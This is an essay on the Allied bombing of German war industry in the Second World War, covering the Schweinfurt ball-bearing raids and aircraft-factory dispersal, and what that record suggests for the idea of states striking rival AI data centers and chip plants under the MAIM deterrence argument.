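# Strategic bombing of war industry as a precedent for targeting AI compute

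## Bombing war industry, and why AI compute is compared with it

Strategic bombing is air attack on the sources of an enemy's military strength rather than on its forces in the field. Its largest test was in the Second World War, when British and American bombers attacked Germany's factories, oil plants, railways and cities. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey then studied German records to assess the effects of the attacks, and published its main findings in its *Summary Report* (1945). Those findings are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some writers on AI rivalry expect states to threaten or strike the data centers and chip plants behind a rival's AI. States have already attacked data centers, though for other reasons. In 2026 Iran hit several in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine hit each other's.

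### Forces and war potential

Aircraft can attack an enemy's current forces or its war potential, meaning the industry, energy and transport that produce and supply those forces. The *Collections* essay on strategic airpower on ACOUP, a historian's blog, sorts air attacks by purpose. Tactical airpower helps to win a battle on the ground. Operational airpower shapes a ground campaign, for instance by cutting bridges so that reserves arrive late. Strategic airpower aims to change the enemy's policy or to win the war by itself.

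Much of the difference is in timing. Bombing a column of tanks weakens an army the same day, while bombing a tank factory reduces the number of tanks it receives in later months, and only if nobody can repair the plant quickly or move the work elsewhere. If the army has tanks in reserve, the effect is delayed further. Attacking war potential therefore helps only if the war lasts long enough for the damage to affect the fighting at the front.

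German planners before the winter of 1941, by contrast, expected to overrun each opponent so fast that its factories would hardly matter, according to the Survey's reconstruction of their thinking. They built an air force to support the army's lightning campaigns and gave little thought to wrecking economies.

### The vital-points theory

The American idea of how to attack an economy came from the Air Corps Tactical School, the US Army's college for air officers. *The Tactical School* (2003), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that the Army wanted the school to teach the support of ground troops. Its instructors instead worked out how bombers might take away an enemy's capacity to make war. By 1933, according to the military history *Airpower in 20th Century*, faculty and students were looking for the rail yards and bridges whose loss would disrupt a whole country's transport.

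The faculty of the Air Corps Tactical School never set the theory down in a single document. West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, pieced it together from lecture notes and course texts. Usually called "industrial web theory", it held that modern war consumes munitions at a rate that only a whole industrial economy can supply. Major Muir Fairchild told students in 1939 that such an economy depends as a whole on the "continued functioning of each one of its individual elements". War strains it even without bombing. Fairchild's example was the United States in the First World War, where speeding up industry had caused fuel shortages, congested transport and labor unrest. An attacker could therefore stop the whole economy by destroying the few elements that everything else needs. Most of the faculty also believed that no defense could stop bombers once they were in the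 air.

The instructors hoped to break the enemy's will as well as its capacity to fight. They opposed direct attacks on civilians, partly on moral grounds and partly because they thought the effects would be temporary, but they expected the loss of power and transport to discourage people. Venable argues in *The Strategic Triangle* that this hope was central. Fairchild claimed that attacking "national structure" would affect the population and the capacity for war equally. Venable calls that assumption dubious and adds that the instructors struggled to explain how a discouraged public would change its government's policy.

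In August 1941, a group made up almost entirely of the school's former students and instructors turned the theory into a plan in nine days. The plan, AWPD-1, listed 154 targets to be destroyed within six months. It ranked electricity first, followed by transportation, oil and aircraft factories. About a year later, its successor, AWPD-42, ranked aircraft and engine factories first, followed by submarine yards, transportation and electricity. Before anyone had seriously tried the original list, American planners had shifted their priorities toward things that German forces used directly.

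The weak premise in this argument is that "each" element of an economy is indispensable. That is true only if the economy has no stocks, idle machines, substitutes or imports to keep production going after a plant is hit. Fairchild was generalizing from an economy running at full capacity, and Germany's was far from that for most of the war. The Survey found that a great deal of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war and that plenty of its machinery was partly unused.

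### The campaign, 1940 to 1945

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) tried daylight raids on German industry in 1940 but stopped when its losses became too high. It then tried to bomb oil, aluminum and aircraft plants at night, but could not find them often enough. It turned next to bombing whole cities, and sent its first thousand-plane raid against Cologne on the night of May 30, 1942. The US Army Air Forces, which began bombing from England that August, kept to daylight raids on specific industries.

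At Casablanca in January 1943, the Allies directed the British and American air forces to pursue the "destruction and dislocation" of Germany's military, industrial and economic system and to undermine civilian morale, until Germany's capacity for armed resistance was fatally weakened. They also named target systems, which are groups of sites attacked together because they make or carry the same thing. A more detailed plan in June put the aircraft industry first, with ball bearings as a complementary target. Allied strategy centered on an invasion of the Continent planned for spring 1944, and the bombers were to prepare the way for it, although some airmen in both forces believed that bombing alone could make Germany surrender.

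Losses in the daylight raids of 1943 nearly broke the American bombing effort. On August 17 about 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt, the center of the ball-bearing industry, and 36 did not return. On October 14 the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers, more than a quarter of the force, and another 138 were damaged. The Americans then stopped flying deep into Germany without fighter escort.

The P-51 Mustang, a long-range fighter that began to arrive in December 1943, changed this. In the last week of February 1944, escorted bombers struck aircraft plants across Germany. The escorts also had new orders to seek out German fighters instead of only shielding the bombers. By spring, the German air force no longer offered effective opposition.

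Allied bombers targeted oil next. They first attacked the synthetic fuel plants on May 12, 1944, but most of the bombing came after the Normandy landings in June. In September they began very heavy attacks on railways and canals inside Germany, which continued as the Allied armies closed in.

Comparisons of these campaigns have to account for their difference in scale. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany in 1943 and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944. Oil and transport may have been better targets than ball bearings, but a much larger air force also attacked them. The Survey noted that a target which gave poor results in 1943 might have given major ones a year later simply because the attack would have been so much heavier.

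### How the Survey worked

The US Secretary of War set up the Survey on November 3, 1944, on a directive from President Roosevelt. Franklin D'Olier chaired it, and its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and Paul Nitze, later a leading Cold War strategist. Its table of organization provided for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men (United States Strategic Bombing Survey, 1987 reprint). Teams followed close behind the front because they feared losing vital records, and four of their members died. They inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, and found German files in bank vaults, barns, caves, a hen house and coffins.

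They also questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving political and military leaders. The method was strong because it checked testimony against written records. Testimony alone was less reliable. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told his interrogators, "The more I have been asked about these things, the clearer they become." For ball bearings, the investigators compared the industry's production records with interviews with its managers, its customers and war production officials. The evidence for steel was even better, because the German government had made producers record lost production and its cause. Those records showed that air-raid alerts reduced steel output more than bomb damage did in 1943.

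The Truman Library's *Records of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey* describes the Survey's aim as providing a basis for judging air power as an instrument of strategy and for planning the future armed forces. Budgets were at stake, and ACOUP points out that a separate air force was hard to justify unless bombing could achieve results of its own. This is a reason to be a little wary of the Survey's verdict that air power was "decisive" in western Europe, and less wary of its many findings that embarrassed the airmen. The Survey's coverage is also incomplete, because its teams could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory.

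Near the start of its report, the Survey warned against assuming that what had or had not worked in Europe would turn out the same way "under other circumstances and other conditions". It called the results "signposts". This caution seems right for a comparison with an industry that did not exist in 1945, and it suggests applying the mechanisms (how stocks, repair and repeated attack interact) but not the percentages.

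### One bomb in five

The most obvious change since 1945 is that bombing has become more accurate. American crews had trained for what they called "pickle barrel" bombing, but over Germany they met cloud, smoke screens, fighters and anti-aircraft fire, and flying in defensive formations spread their bombs over a wide area. The Survey found that over the whole war, only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed within the target area, which the air forces defined as a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet around the aiming point. In the best month, February 1945, 70 percent did.

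A bomb that landed inside the circle could still miss its target, because the circle covers about 72 acres. Bombers did little better against large plants. ACOUP cites a figure that 84 percent of the bombs aimed at Leuna, a synthetic oil plant covering 1.2 square miles, missed the plant in raids from May to November 1944. Leuna was a hard target because crews often had to attack it in bad weather.

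When a German industry recovered quickly, most of the bombs may have missed, or they may have hit and the economy absorbed the damage. Guided weapons solve the first problem but not the second, so much of what the bombing record can teach about AI depends on knowing which one explains each recovery.

### AI compute as an industry

AI compute is the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI models, along with the data centers that house and power those chips. To train a model, thousands of chips process a vast body of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for tasks such as answering questions, writing software or sorting through satellite images. A strike that interrupts training deprives the victim of a future model or delays it by some months, while a strike on inference stops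 work that somebody is relying on now.

AI is a heavy industry. A single 100-megawatt AI data center takes about 2,700 tons of copper, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), along with up to 200 tons of special steel for its transformers and a concrete and steel shell that weighs over 50,000 tons. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College note that one rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, and that a single training run could soon need a gigawatt, enough for a city. Like the industrial targets of 1943, the sites are large, fixed and expensive. Most have backup generators, but they still depend on local power, water and data lines that an enemy could also attack.

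Data centers are said to be militarily important, but their importance is hard to measure. Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, writes that they "now anchor military power", and Ma (2026), in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, reports a retired general's view that a shortage of compute would be "catastrophic". Countries at war have started to target them. Iranian strikes hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes how Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

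### The claim that sabotage is easier than defense

The best-known argument for threatening AI compute is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They compare AI chips to uranium. They argue that if AI systems can do the work of skilled people, a nation's strength will depend on how capable its systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would also speed up every kind of military innovation at once.

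Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state races for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The state could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Because every state can foresee the sabotage, none should dare to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their ladder of escalation runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical strikes on data centers, which they consider "likely unnecessary", and finally to wider hostilities.

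MAIM depends on sabotage being easier than defense, and its proponents argue that it is. Data centers above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling a giant supercomputer underground is also a hard engineering problem, and the site would be very difficult to expand later. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the owner values.

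These are mostly reasons to think that an attack would reach its target. The Tactical School's instructors were also most confident about this. They were wrong about unescorted bombers, but the Allies did eventually reach almost any target they chose, and their difficulties came after the attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage would be easy, but they do not estimate how long a damaged project would stay down or how soon its owner could resume work elsewhere.

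### What the German record can answer

The record of the 1940s provides evidence on how much output an attack removes, how long the loss lasts, and whether the victim's forces grow weaker as a result. A hypothetical example shows how these are related. Suppose an attack halves an industry's output, and repairs restore it evenly over six months. The total loss is a month and a half of normal production. If the industry's users hold two months' supply, they can cover the loss from stock, and the army has no shortage. Now suppose the bombers return just as the plant recovers and do the same damage again. The total loss rises toward three months of production, so the stock runs out partway through the second round of repairs and the army then runs short.

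The doubtful step in the comparison with AI is that lost output weakens armed forces. A tank division without fuel stops moving, but a state that loses a training run still has every weapon it had the day before, including those it could use to retaliate. MAIM targets a capability that the victim does not have yet, so its effect may be best measured as delay, except where armed forces already rely on inference for their daily work.

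## Why losing ball bearings did not stop German arms production

Ball bearings looked like the sort of element that Fairchild had told his students to look for. A bearing is a ring of steel balls or rollers that lets a shaft turn under load with little friction, and submarines, tanks and aircraft need many of them. One Junkers Ju 388 bomber contained 1,056, according to Rotax's *Sachs engines and their important role in the war effort*. The German aircraft industry alone used 2.4 million a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010).

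Schweinfurt, a Bavarian town of some 60,000 people, made about half of Germany's ball bearings. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, describes how Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare came to recommend the town as a target. Its account of bearings relies largely on the Survey's detailed report on the industry. By the autumn of 1942 the ministry had calculated that Schweinfurt supplied 52 percent of German bearings, and the Survey's postwar figure was the same by value (45 percent by number). Plants in Berlin, Stuttgart and Steyr in Austria made another 29 percent by value, and 35 small plants made the rest. The ministry concluded that wrecking Schweinfurt would hurt every arms industry that used bearings.

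Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, disagreed. Most of his objections were about finding and hitting the town, but he also suggested that the Germans might have larger stocks of bearings than the ministry supposed and might press Sweden for more. Webster and Frankland remark that Harris was hardly qualified to overrule the economists on such questions, but that his assumptions were much closer to the truth.

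The Americans bombed the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt before they had long-range escort fighters. Haywood Hansell, one of their air planners, explains in *Execution and Evaluation* that they feared the Germans would notice how vulnerable the factories were and disperse them.

### Two raids and a four-month pause

The plan for August 17, 1943, was for one force to bomb the Messerschmitt works at Regensburg and draw off the German fighters, with a larger force heading for Schweinfurt minutes behind it. Fog kept the Schweinfurt bombers on the ground for about five hours, and by the time they crossed the coast the fighters had refueled and rearmed. The delay helps explain the loss of 36 bombers. Only the first three groups had an unobstructed approach to the factories, and many bombs from the other six missed.

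The Survey found that Schweinfurt's output in September was 35 percent of its level before the raid. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, gave the fall in production as 38 percent in his memoirs. The two figures probably agree, because Schweinfurt made half the country's bearings, so a 65 percent loss there would have cut national output by about a third.

The raid of October 14 was more accurate, though the Americans lost more than a quarter of the force. It badly damaged a department that made balls for its own factory and two others. Cartwright, in *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids*, quotes Speer's recollection that oil baths for the bearings had fed serious fires in the machine shops. Speer put the production loss this time at 67 percent, which makes sense only for Schweinfurt itself, since other towns made half of Germany's bearings. British analysts estimated the damage at a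 month and a half of production, and Webster and Frankland judge that estimate about right.

After those losses the Americans did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months, until escort fighters could go with them. On February 24 and 25, 1944, they sent 266 bombers by day and the RAF sent 734 by night. Other raids hit the plants in Berlin, Stuttgart and Steyr, and by the end of the month production in all four places had almost stopped. German bearing output was down by half in April but was back to its pre-raid level by the autumn.

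German arms production kept rising throughout the Allied campaign against ball bearings. The campaign used about 12,000 tons of bombs, half of one percent of what the Allies dropped in the European war. Walden counts 22 raids on Schweinfurt, with 7,933 tons of bombs.

### Where the missing bearings came from

The largest cushion was a stock of bearings that nobody had known about. According to Webster and Frankland, German industry held six to twelve months' supply of nearly every kind. Most of it was held by the firms that used bearings, with little left at the firms that made them. The Ministry of Economic Warfare had considered whether such large stocks might exist, but dismissed the idea because hoarding on that scale was contrary to normal business practice. German manufacturers in fact kept far larger stocks than British or American ones.

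The German government also did not know how many bearings firms held until after the October raid, when it ordered a census, with severe penalties for false returns. By November 9, firms had reported eight million. Officials took four and a half million of these from firms with a surplus and gave them to firms that were running short.

The eight million bearings counted in the census were far less than six months' supply. In an interrogation reprinted by the military history site EUCMH (2022), Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production for the German air force, estimated from memory that total production before the raids was 11 to 12 million bearings a month. By that estimate, eight million was about three weeks' worth.

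Part of the explanation may be that most of the stock was in transit. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reproduces the signed answers that Speer gave on July 11, 1945. One of the remedies he listed was to cut the time bearings took to get from factory to user, which had been six to eight months, to 14 days. If delivery takes six months, six months' supply is in transit, so cutting it to two weeks releases about five and a half months' supply, although only once. If the census mainly counted bearings in storerooms, both figures could be right.

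German manufacturers also coped by using fewer ball bearings. Speer reported savings of 50 to 60 percent in the bearings that various kinds of equipment needed, partly from fitting other types. Often the substitute was a plain bearing, in which the shaft slides in a sleeve instead of rolling on balls. Milch thought the aircraft industry had found substitutes for about 60 percent of the ball bearings it used. The easiest savings were in airframes, where Milch believed designers had used so many ball bearings more because of the makers' skillful propaganda than out of necessity. Aircraft engines still needed ball bearings, so the industry drew on stocks for them, including one store near Magdeburg that held several months' supply of every type.

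Imports mattered more for the types of bearing they provided than for their volume. German plants met about three-quarters of the country's needs, and the Swedish firm SKF supplied roughly an eighth from its factory at Gothenburg. Factories in Paris and Turin made most of the rest. Britain had persuaded Sweden to cap the value of its exports, but SKF could still choose which bearings to send. SKF, which owned large factories in Germany, sent the types the Germans were shortest of. In May 1944 the United States authorized an envoy to spend $30 million buying up SKF's output, according to a news report in Papers Past's *Swedish Ball-Bearings*. A new agreement in June cut the quantities and stopped SKF from concentrating on the scarcest types. Exports ended in October, when German production had largely recovered. Speer thought less of the Swedish supply than the Allies did. He recalled that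 efforts to get more bearings from Sweden, Switzerland and the army's reserves had "only slight success", though in a later interview he described the army's stocks as more helpful.

The Survey found that in most such raids, bombs brought down factory buildings far more easily than they destroyed the lathes and grinders inside. At the bearing plants, blast walls protected the machines, and only 10 percent of the machines were seriously damaged. Fewer than a third of the bombs in the August raid weighed 1,000 pounds, and Hansell concedes that the bombs were too light to wreck heavy machinery. In an account that EUCMH (2022) reprints, the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt described workers at his own plants clearing the rubble off machine tools, stretching a tarpaulin over the rafters and starting again. The Germans also replaced lost machines faster than the Allies expected. The British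 ministry assumed that a new machine would take nine months to build, but German toolmakers built one in four, and some were already on order for a planned expansion.

These measures would not have happened so quickly without someone to force them through. Officials had drawn up a dispersal plan in 1942, but on the morning after the October raid Hermann Göring learned, to general alarm, that hardly anyone had begun to carry it out. After the raid, Speer made Philip Kessler, one of his most energetic officials, special commissioner for bearings, with first call on labor and materials. Kessler worked through the bearing makers' existing joint committee instead of building a new organization. The committee had already been reducing the number of bearing types, and it now gained the power to control every order and tell each firm what to make. The army found sites for dispersed workshops, and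 the machine-tool industry equipped them.

### How long a stock lasts

The effect of these cushions together depends on a simple division:

time until shortage = stock ÷ (monthly demand after savings − monthly supply still arriving)

Suppose that Germany needed 12 million bearings a month, the top of Milch's range. That figure is only a recollection, but the Survey's table of the industry implies a similar one. It lists about 8.4 million bearings for the German plants. If that is a month's output and it met three-quarters of the need, the total need was about 11.2 million. Suppose also that bombing halved the supply to six million. The table below shows the result for two very different stock figures, the census count of eight million and the low end of Webster and Frankland's range, which is six months' supply (72 million). The savings of a quarter and a half are illustrative, though Speer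 and Milch both claimed at least a half.

| Supply still arriving each month | Demand each month | A stock of 8 million lasts | A stock of 72 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 12 million (no savings) | 6 weeks | 12 months |
| 6 million | 9 million (a quarter saved) | under 3 months | 24 months |
| 6 million | 6 million (half saved) | no shortage | no shortage |
| none | 12 million (no savings) | 3 weeks | 6 months |
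| none | 6 million (half saved) | 6 weeks | 12 months |

Savings and stocks multiply each other's effect. In the first three rows, the bombers have destroyed half the supply. Saving a quarter of demand then halves the gap between demand and supply, so any stock lasts twice as long. Saving half closes the gap, and the size of the stock no longer matters. An attacker who looks only at lost output would see the same result in all three rows.

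The calculation makes the defender's position look better than it was, because it treats savings as immediate and all bearings as interchangeable. Engineers needed months to redesign equipment, and a firm with a million small bearings has an immediate shortage if it has none of the large ones its engines need. The census and the Swedish imports were valuable because together they got the right bearings to the right factories.

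### Speer's four months

The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production". Galbraith, one of its directors, later called the attacks "sadly useless" in an essay in Outlook India. Speer also wrote that no tank or plane went unbuilt for lack of bearings. But he maintained that the Allies had thrown away a success they already had, and that sustained attacks would have stopped arms production completely in about four months.

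Defenders of the raids often quote that claim. Hansell gives a short form of it, as Speer's answer to a question about "concerted and continuous attacks", and takes it as proof that the target was well chosen. But in the signed answers, Speer attached demanding conditions. The Allies would have had to attack every bearing plant at the same time, then repeat the attacks three or four times at two-week intervals without waiting to see what they had hit. After that, for six months, they would have had to strike each attempt at rebuilding with two heavy raids every eight weeks.

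No air force could have done this in 1943. Greater Germany had 42 bearing plants, there were others in France and Italy, and the Gothenburg factory was in neutral Sweden. At the loss rate of October 14, four raids without replacements would have left the Americans with little more than a quarter of their bombers.

Whether putting every bearing plant out of action would have stopped arms production depends on how long the stocks would have lasted. In his memoirs Speer put them at only six to eight weeks' supply. On that estimate his timetable is reasonable, since factories would have run short within two months and stopped some time later, when they had used up the bearings in half-finished machines. But if the stocks were six months' supply or more, and designers could halve the demand, German industry could have lasted about a year with no new bearings. Webster and Frankland conclude that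 Speer's claim "can hardly stand" against what investigators found after the war. They point out that when Speer warned Hitler in 1943 that further attacks would halt arms production, he did not yet know how large the stocks were. The American official history came to much the same view, while the Survey's own team declined to judge what would have happened.

Early 1944 is a partial test. The February raids and their aftermath halved German bearing output by April. If the census had counted all the stock and nobody had saved any bearings, the table suggests that shortages would have appeared within about six weeks. The Ministry of Economic Warfare was watching anxiously for them, but in July it had to admit that it still had found none. So the stocks were larger than the census figure, or the Germans really had saved bearings, and probably both. Speer is more convincing on the narrower point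 that bombing Schweinfurt again soon after October would have hurt more than the February raid did, because by February the Germans had already moved 34 percent of the plants' resources elsewhere.

The Survey's verdict has limits too. A German witness in EUCMH's *The Effects of Allied Bombing of Germany* (2022) said that the new jet aircraft were held up by a lack of fuel, "but also by ball-bearings" and some metal parts. Messerschmitt, whose firm built the main jet fighter, said that it never lacked bearings, and he was better placed to know about his own production lines. Perhaps more important, the Survey measured finished weapons, so its verdict leaves out the work of the toolmakers, builders and managers who spent the winter rescuing the bearing industry when they could have been doing something else, and of the men whom factories sent to Schweinfurt with knapsacks to collect each day's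 bearings. That diverted work is hard to quantify.

### What concentration is worth

The ministry knew remarkably well where the Germans made bearings. Nearly all its mistakes were about what would happen after the factories were bombed. It underestimated the Germans' stocks, how quickly they could replace machines and how far they could use substitutes, and it overestimated the damage bombs did to machine tools. It also failed to foresee how much SKF would help Germany within the terms of the export agreement, or how much effort a frightened German government would put into a single component.

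An attacker will usually know more about how concentrated an industry is than about how long its customers could manage without it, and will therefore tend to overrate concentrated targets. A factory is large, stays in one place and appears in trade records and aerial photographs. Stocks of its products are spread across thousands of storerooms and railway wagons, and in 1943 even the German government could count them only by threatening its own manufacturers. Those who single out AI chip plants because there are so few of them also need to estimate how long the plants' customers could manage without new chips.

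Concentrated production still helps an attacker. Webster and Frankland thought Schweinfurt as good a target as any in Germany, and perhaps the most rewarding at the time, because the same bombs would have done less harm to arms production in another city. But even the best available target may not be decisive. Concentration reduces the effort needed for the first strike. Whether that strike causes a shortage depends on how much slack the industry has and how soon the attacker can return.

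The attacker's advantage also disappears once the industry disperses. Hansell and his colleagues attacked early so that the Germans would not have time to disperse, but their force was too small to destroy the plants, and the raids prompted the Germans to start dispersing. By the time the Allies could return in strength, Schweinfurt was no longer the bottleneck they had planned to destroy. An attacker who can strike a concentrated industry once but not again for months therefore has a good case for waiting.

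In July 1944, the ministry reported that bearing production had fallen by more than half. Harris replied that such a loss ought to have been fatal if bearings were as vital as the ministry's experts had always said. This was a fair criticism of their advice on bearings, but it strengthened his conviction that all such targets were "panaceas". He took the same attitude to oil, where the experts' advice was much sounder.

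## How aircraft production was dispersed and what that cost

The Allies gave the German aircraft industry priority over ball bearings because they wanted control of the air before they invaded.

Germany had built its aircraft industry with air attack in mind. The Air Ministry limited most factory buildings to about 75,000 square feet, so a typical plant was a cluster of buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres, and two or more plants usually made each important model. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) put spare capacity before the bombing at 100 percent or more, so the industry could have doubled its output by adding a second shift. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, had not asked for the extra aircraft. Early in the war its chief of staff, Hans Jeschonnek, said he would not know what to do with more than 360 fighters a month.

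### The attacks and the recovery

In 1943 the Allies dropped 5,092 tons of bombs on 14 aircraft plants, most of which built airframes (aircraft without their engines). The Luftwaffe accepted 725 Messerschmitt Me 109s, its standard single-engine fighter, in July, 536 in September and 357 in December. Acceptances of its other main fighter, the Focke-Wulf Fw 190, fell from 325 in July to 203 in December. Bomb damage explains only part of the fall. Some firms had started to move their workshops, which interrupted production, and bad weather delayed the flights required before acceptance. Some of the aircraft missing from the December figures were therefore probably accepted in early 1944.

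In the last week of February 1944, escorted bombers dropped another 3,636 tons on aircraft plants. Within a few weeks they had hit every aircraft plant in Germany that the Allies knew of. Otto Saur, an armaments official close to Hitler, estimated that by March 1 bombs had damaged three-quarters of the airframe factories, some very badly. Horace Gilbert, in *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946), an essay he wrote after working in the Aircraft Division, reports that German officials estimated the February raids eliminated half of scheduled output for two and a half months. Yet production of single-engine fighters rose by 30 percent in March, and by September it had tripled.

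German records show that the Luftwaffe accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, against 15,596 in 1942. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey used these figures in its summary report but doubted them. It found production in any single month hard to establish, could not discover what had happened to many of the fighters, and allowed that some might exist only in inflated statistics. The survey's Aircraft Division added that the rise was less impressive by weight, because Germany was switching from bombers to small fighters, though its own figures show little difference in the crucial months. From February to July 1944, monthly output rose 109 percent by number of aircraft and 98 percent by airframe weight.

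Allied analysts missed the recovery. Their estimates for 1943 had been close, but for the first half of 1944 they put German output at 655 single-engine fighters a month, when the actual figure was 1,581. Aerial photographs showed collapsed roofs much more clearly than the condition of the machines underneath. The Survey's teams later visited the airframe plants and judged more than 60 percent of the wartime estimates of equipment damage to be poor.

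### How the Fighter Staff raised output

Before 1944 the Luftwaffe managed its own aircraft procurement, while Speer's ministry controlled most of the materials and favored the army. Milch, who ran aircraft production, could not get enough steel forgings and other supplies. In late February 1944 he and Speer set up a joint emergency body, the Fighter Staff, and Saur took it over within days with Hitler's backing. The Fighter Staff had to build more fighters and disperse the factories at the same time, although each task made the other harder.

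Factories used their idle capacity by going over to double shifts and a seven-day week. Working hours rose from between 50 and 60 a week to 72, and workers on the longer week received three times as much meat, along with cognac, cigarettes and chocolate. The extra shifts made up for much of the floor space that bombs had destroyed and built up a reserve of parts so that assembly could continue while a workshop moved.

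When a firm had to disperse, it first looked for a building, such as an old textile mill, using the Air Ministry's neglected 1942 plan as a guide. Once it had parts in reserve, it moved its machines and its jigs, the frames that hold pieces in position during assembly. German jigs were well suited to dispersal because workers could unbolt and adjust them. Each plant checked its jigs against a master copy so that parts from different workshops would fit together. The authorities then ordered the workers to follow, and the new site operated as a branch of the firm.

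The planners also wanted more than one source for every part. In May 1944 bombing disabled the Posen plant that made all of Focke-Wulf's tail assemblies. Two other firms built the same fighter under license, so officials sent Focke-Wulf identical assemblies from those firms' reserves while the Posen work moved to scattered sites.

Saur planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones. Gilbert puts the number of sites at 329 for the moves of March and April 1944, while the Aircraft Division found about 300 at the end of the war. Engine makers spread the work of 51 plants over 249 locations between April and August.

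Saur also claimed to have cut the number of aircraft types from 45 in February to nine in September. The Survey's summary report counts this among the Fighter Staff's achievements, but the Aircraft Division found that the records did not support the claim. Such a cut would also have helped less than it appears, since three basic designs already made up 74 percent of the aircraft built in 1944. The number of Me 109 versions doubled that year, from five to ten. Ending production of most bombers probably helped more. In August officials moved 20,000 workers from bomber plants to fighter production.

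The quickest gains came from parts that factories had already made. In August and October 1943, months before the Fighter Staff existed, the Air Ministry had issued much larger production programs, and firms had ordered materials to match. Bombs that autumn mainly hit final assembly, so parts kept arriving at workshops that could not use them. For example, if suppliers deliver parts for 1,000 aircraft a month and bomb damage halves assembly for two months, parts for 1,000 aircraft pile up. Once the assembly shops recover, they can finish 1,500 aircraft a month for the next two months with the same supply of parts, if they have the room and the workers.

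Saur got this half-finished work moving. He used couriers to hurry scarce materials to the factories, and his staff threatened to send managers to the Dachau concentration camp. The Aircraft Division thought the accumulated parts best explained the results of March and April, and that Saur had essentially carried out the October program two months late. Such an increase lasts only until the parts run out, but production kept rising until July because manufacturers had meanwhile put more material into the early stages of work.

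### What dispersal cost

Moving a factory could reduce output as much as bombing it. Junkers spent about 50 million marks on dispersal, and moving its engine work into tunnels at Nordhausen set production back by three months. Dispersal set the engine maker BMW back further. The company began moving from Munich to a railway tunnel in Alsace in June 1944 and finished in September, just as the Allied armies approached. It then moved everything back to scattered sites around Munich, which took until November. BMW lost more engine production to these moves than to the earlier bombing.

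Dispersed factories also needed more workers to move materials, inspect parts and chase deliveries. Frydag, the industrialist who headed the main committee for aircraft, estimated that this added 20 percent to the workforce and raised the share of such indirect workers from a little over 40 percent to a little over 50 percent. The two estimates are consistent, since a plant with 100 workers, 40 of them indirect, that adds 20 more indirect workers would have 60 out of 120. Toolmakers had to equip hundreds of small workshops as well as replace tools destroyed by bombs, and the resulting shortage of tools is one reason output fell behind schedule in the second half of 1944.

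Workshops hundreds of miles apart now made parts for the same fighter, so assembly depended on the railways, much as computing work split among several data centers depends on the network links between them. When the Allies wrecked German transport that autumn, even assembly plants that were hard to bomb ran short of engines and parts. The Aircraft Division concluded that dispersal had "defeated itself".

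The effect on quality was smaller. Göring complained that landing wheels did not always match, because several workshops made the same part. But the division found no conclusive evidence that production faults had reduced performance by more than 5 to 10 percent, and tests in England in 1945 suggested that quality had held up. Spare parts were a more serious problem. Saur limited the number of parts set aside for repairs so that he could report as many new aircraft as possible, a practice that can reduce the number of aircraft able to fly even as the total grows.

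By the summer of 1944, the Germans were trying to bring production back together underground. They moved V-2 rocket production first, then jet engines and other high-priority work. Daimler-Benz put part of its engine production in a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where damp damaged the machine tools and falling rock killed workers. Bombing did little harm inside the mine, but it cut off the electricity by hitting local power plants, and in spring 1945 attacks on nearby roads and railways stopped work altogether. The managers concluded that an underground factory needed at least its own power, water, forge and foundry.

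Messerschmitt also hid small wooden factories in forests. For the Survey, its officials compared one of these with an underground plant.

| | Forest factory at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Production space planned | 60,000 square feet | 45,000 square feet |
| Production space built | 60,000 square feet | 27,000 square feet |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
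| Cost | 0.7 million marks | 4.1 million marks |
| Working time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | none |

The forest factory cost about 12 marks per square foot of production space, while the underground plant would have cost about 90 even at its full planned size. The Allies noticed jets taking off from a nearby highway but never located any of the forest factories. Hiding production was therefore much cheaper than protecting it, at least for work that fitted into a long wooden shed. The Germans built only a few forest factories, and only in the last months of the war.

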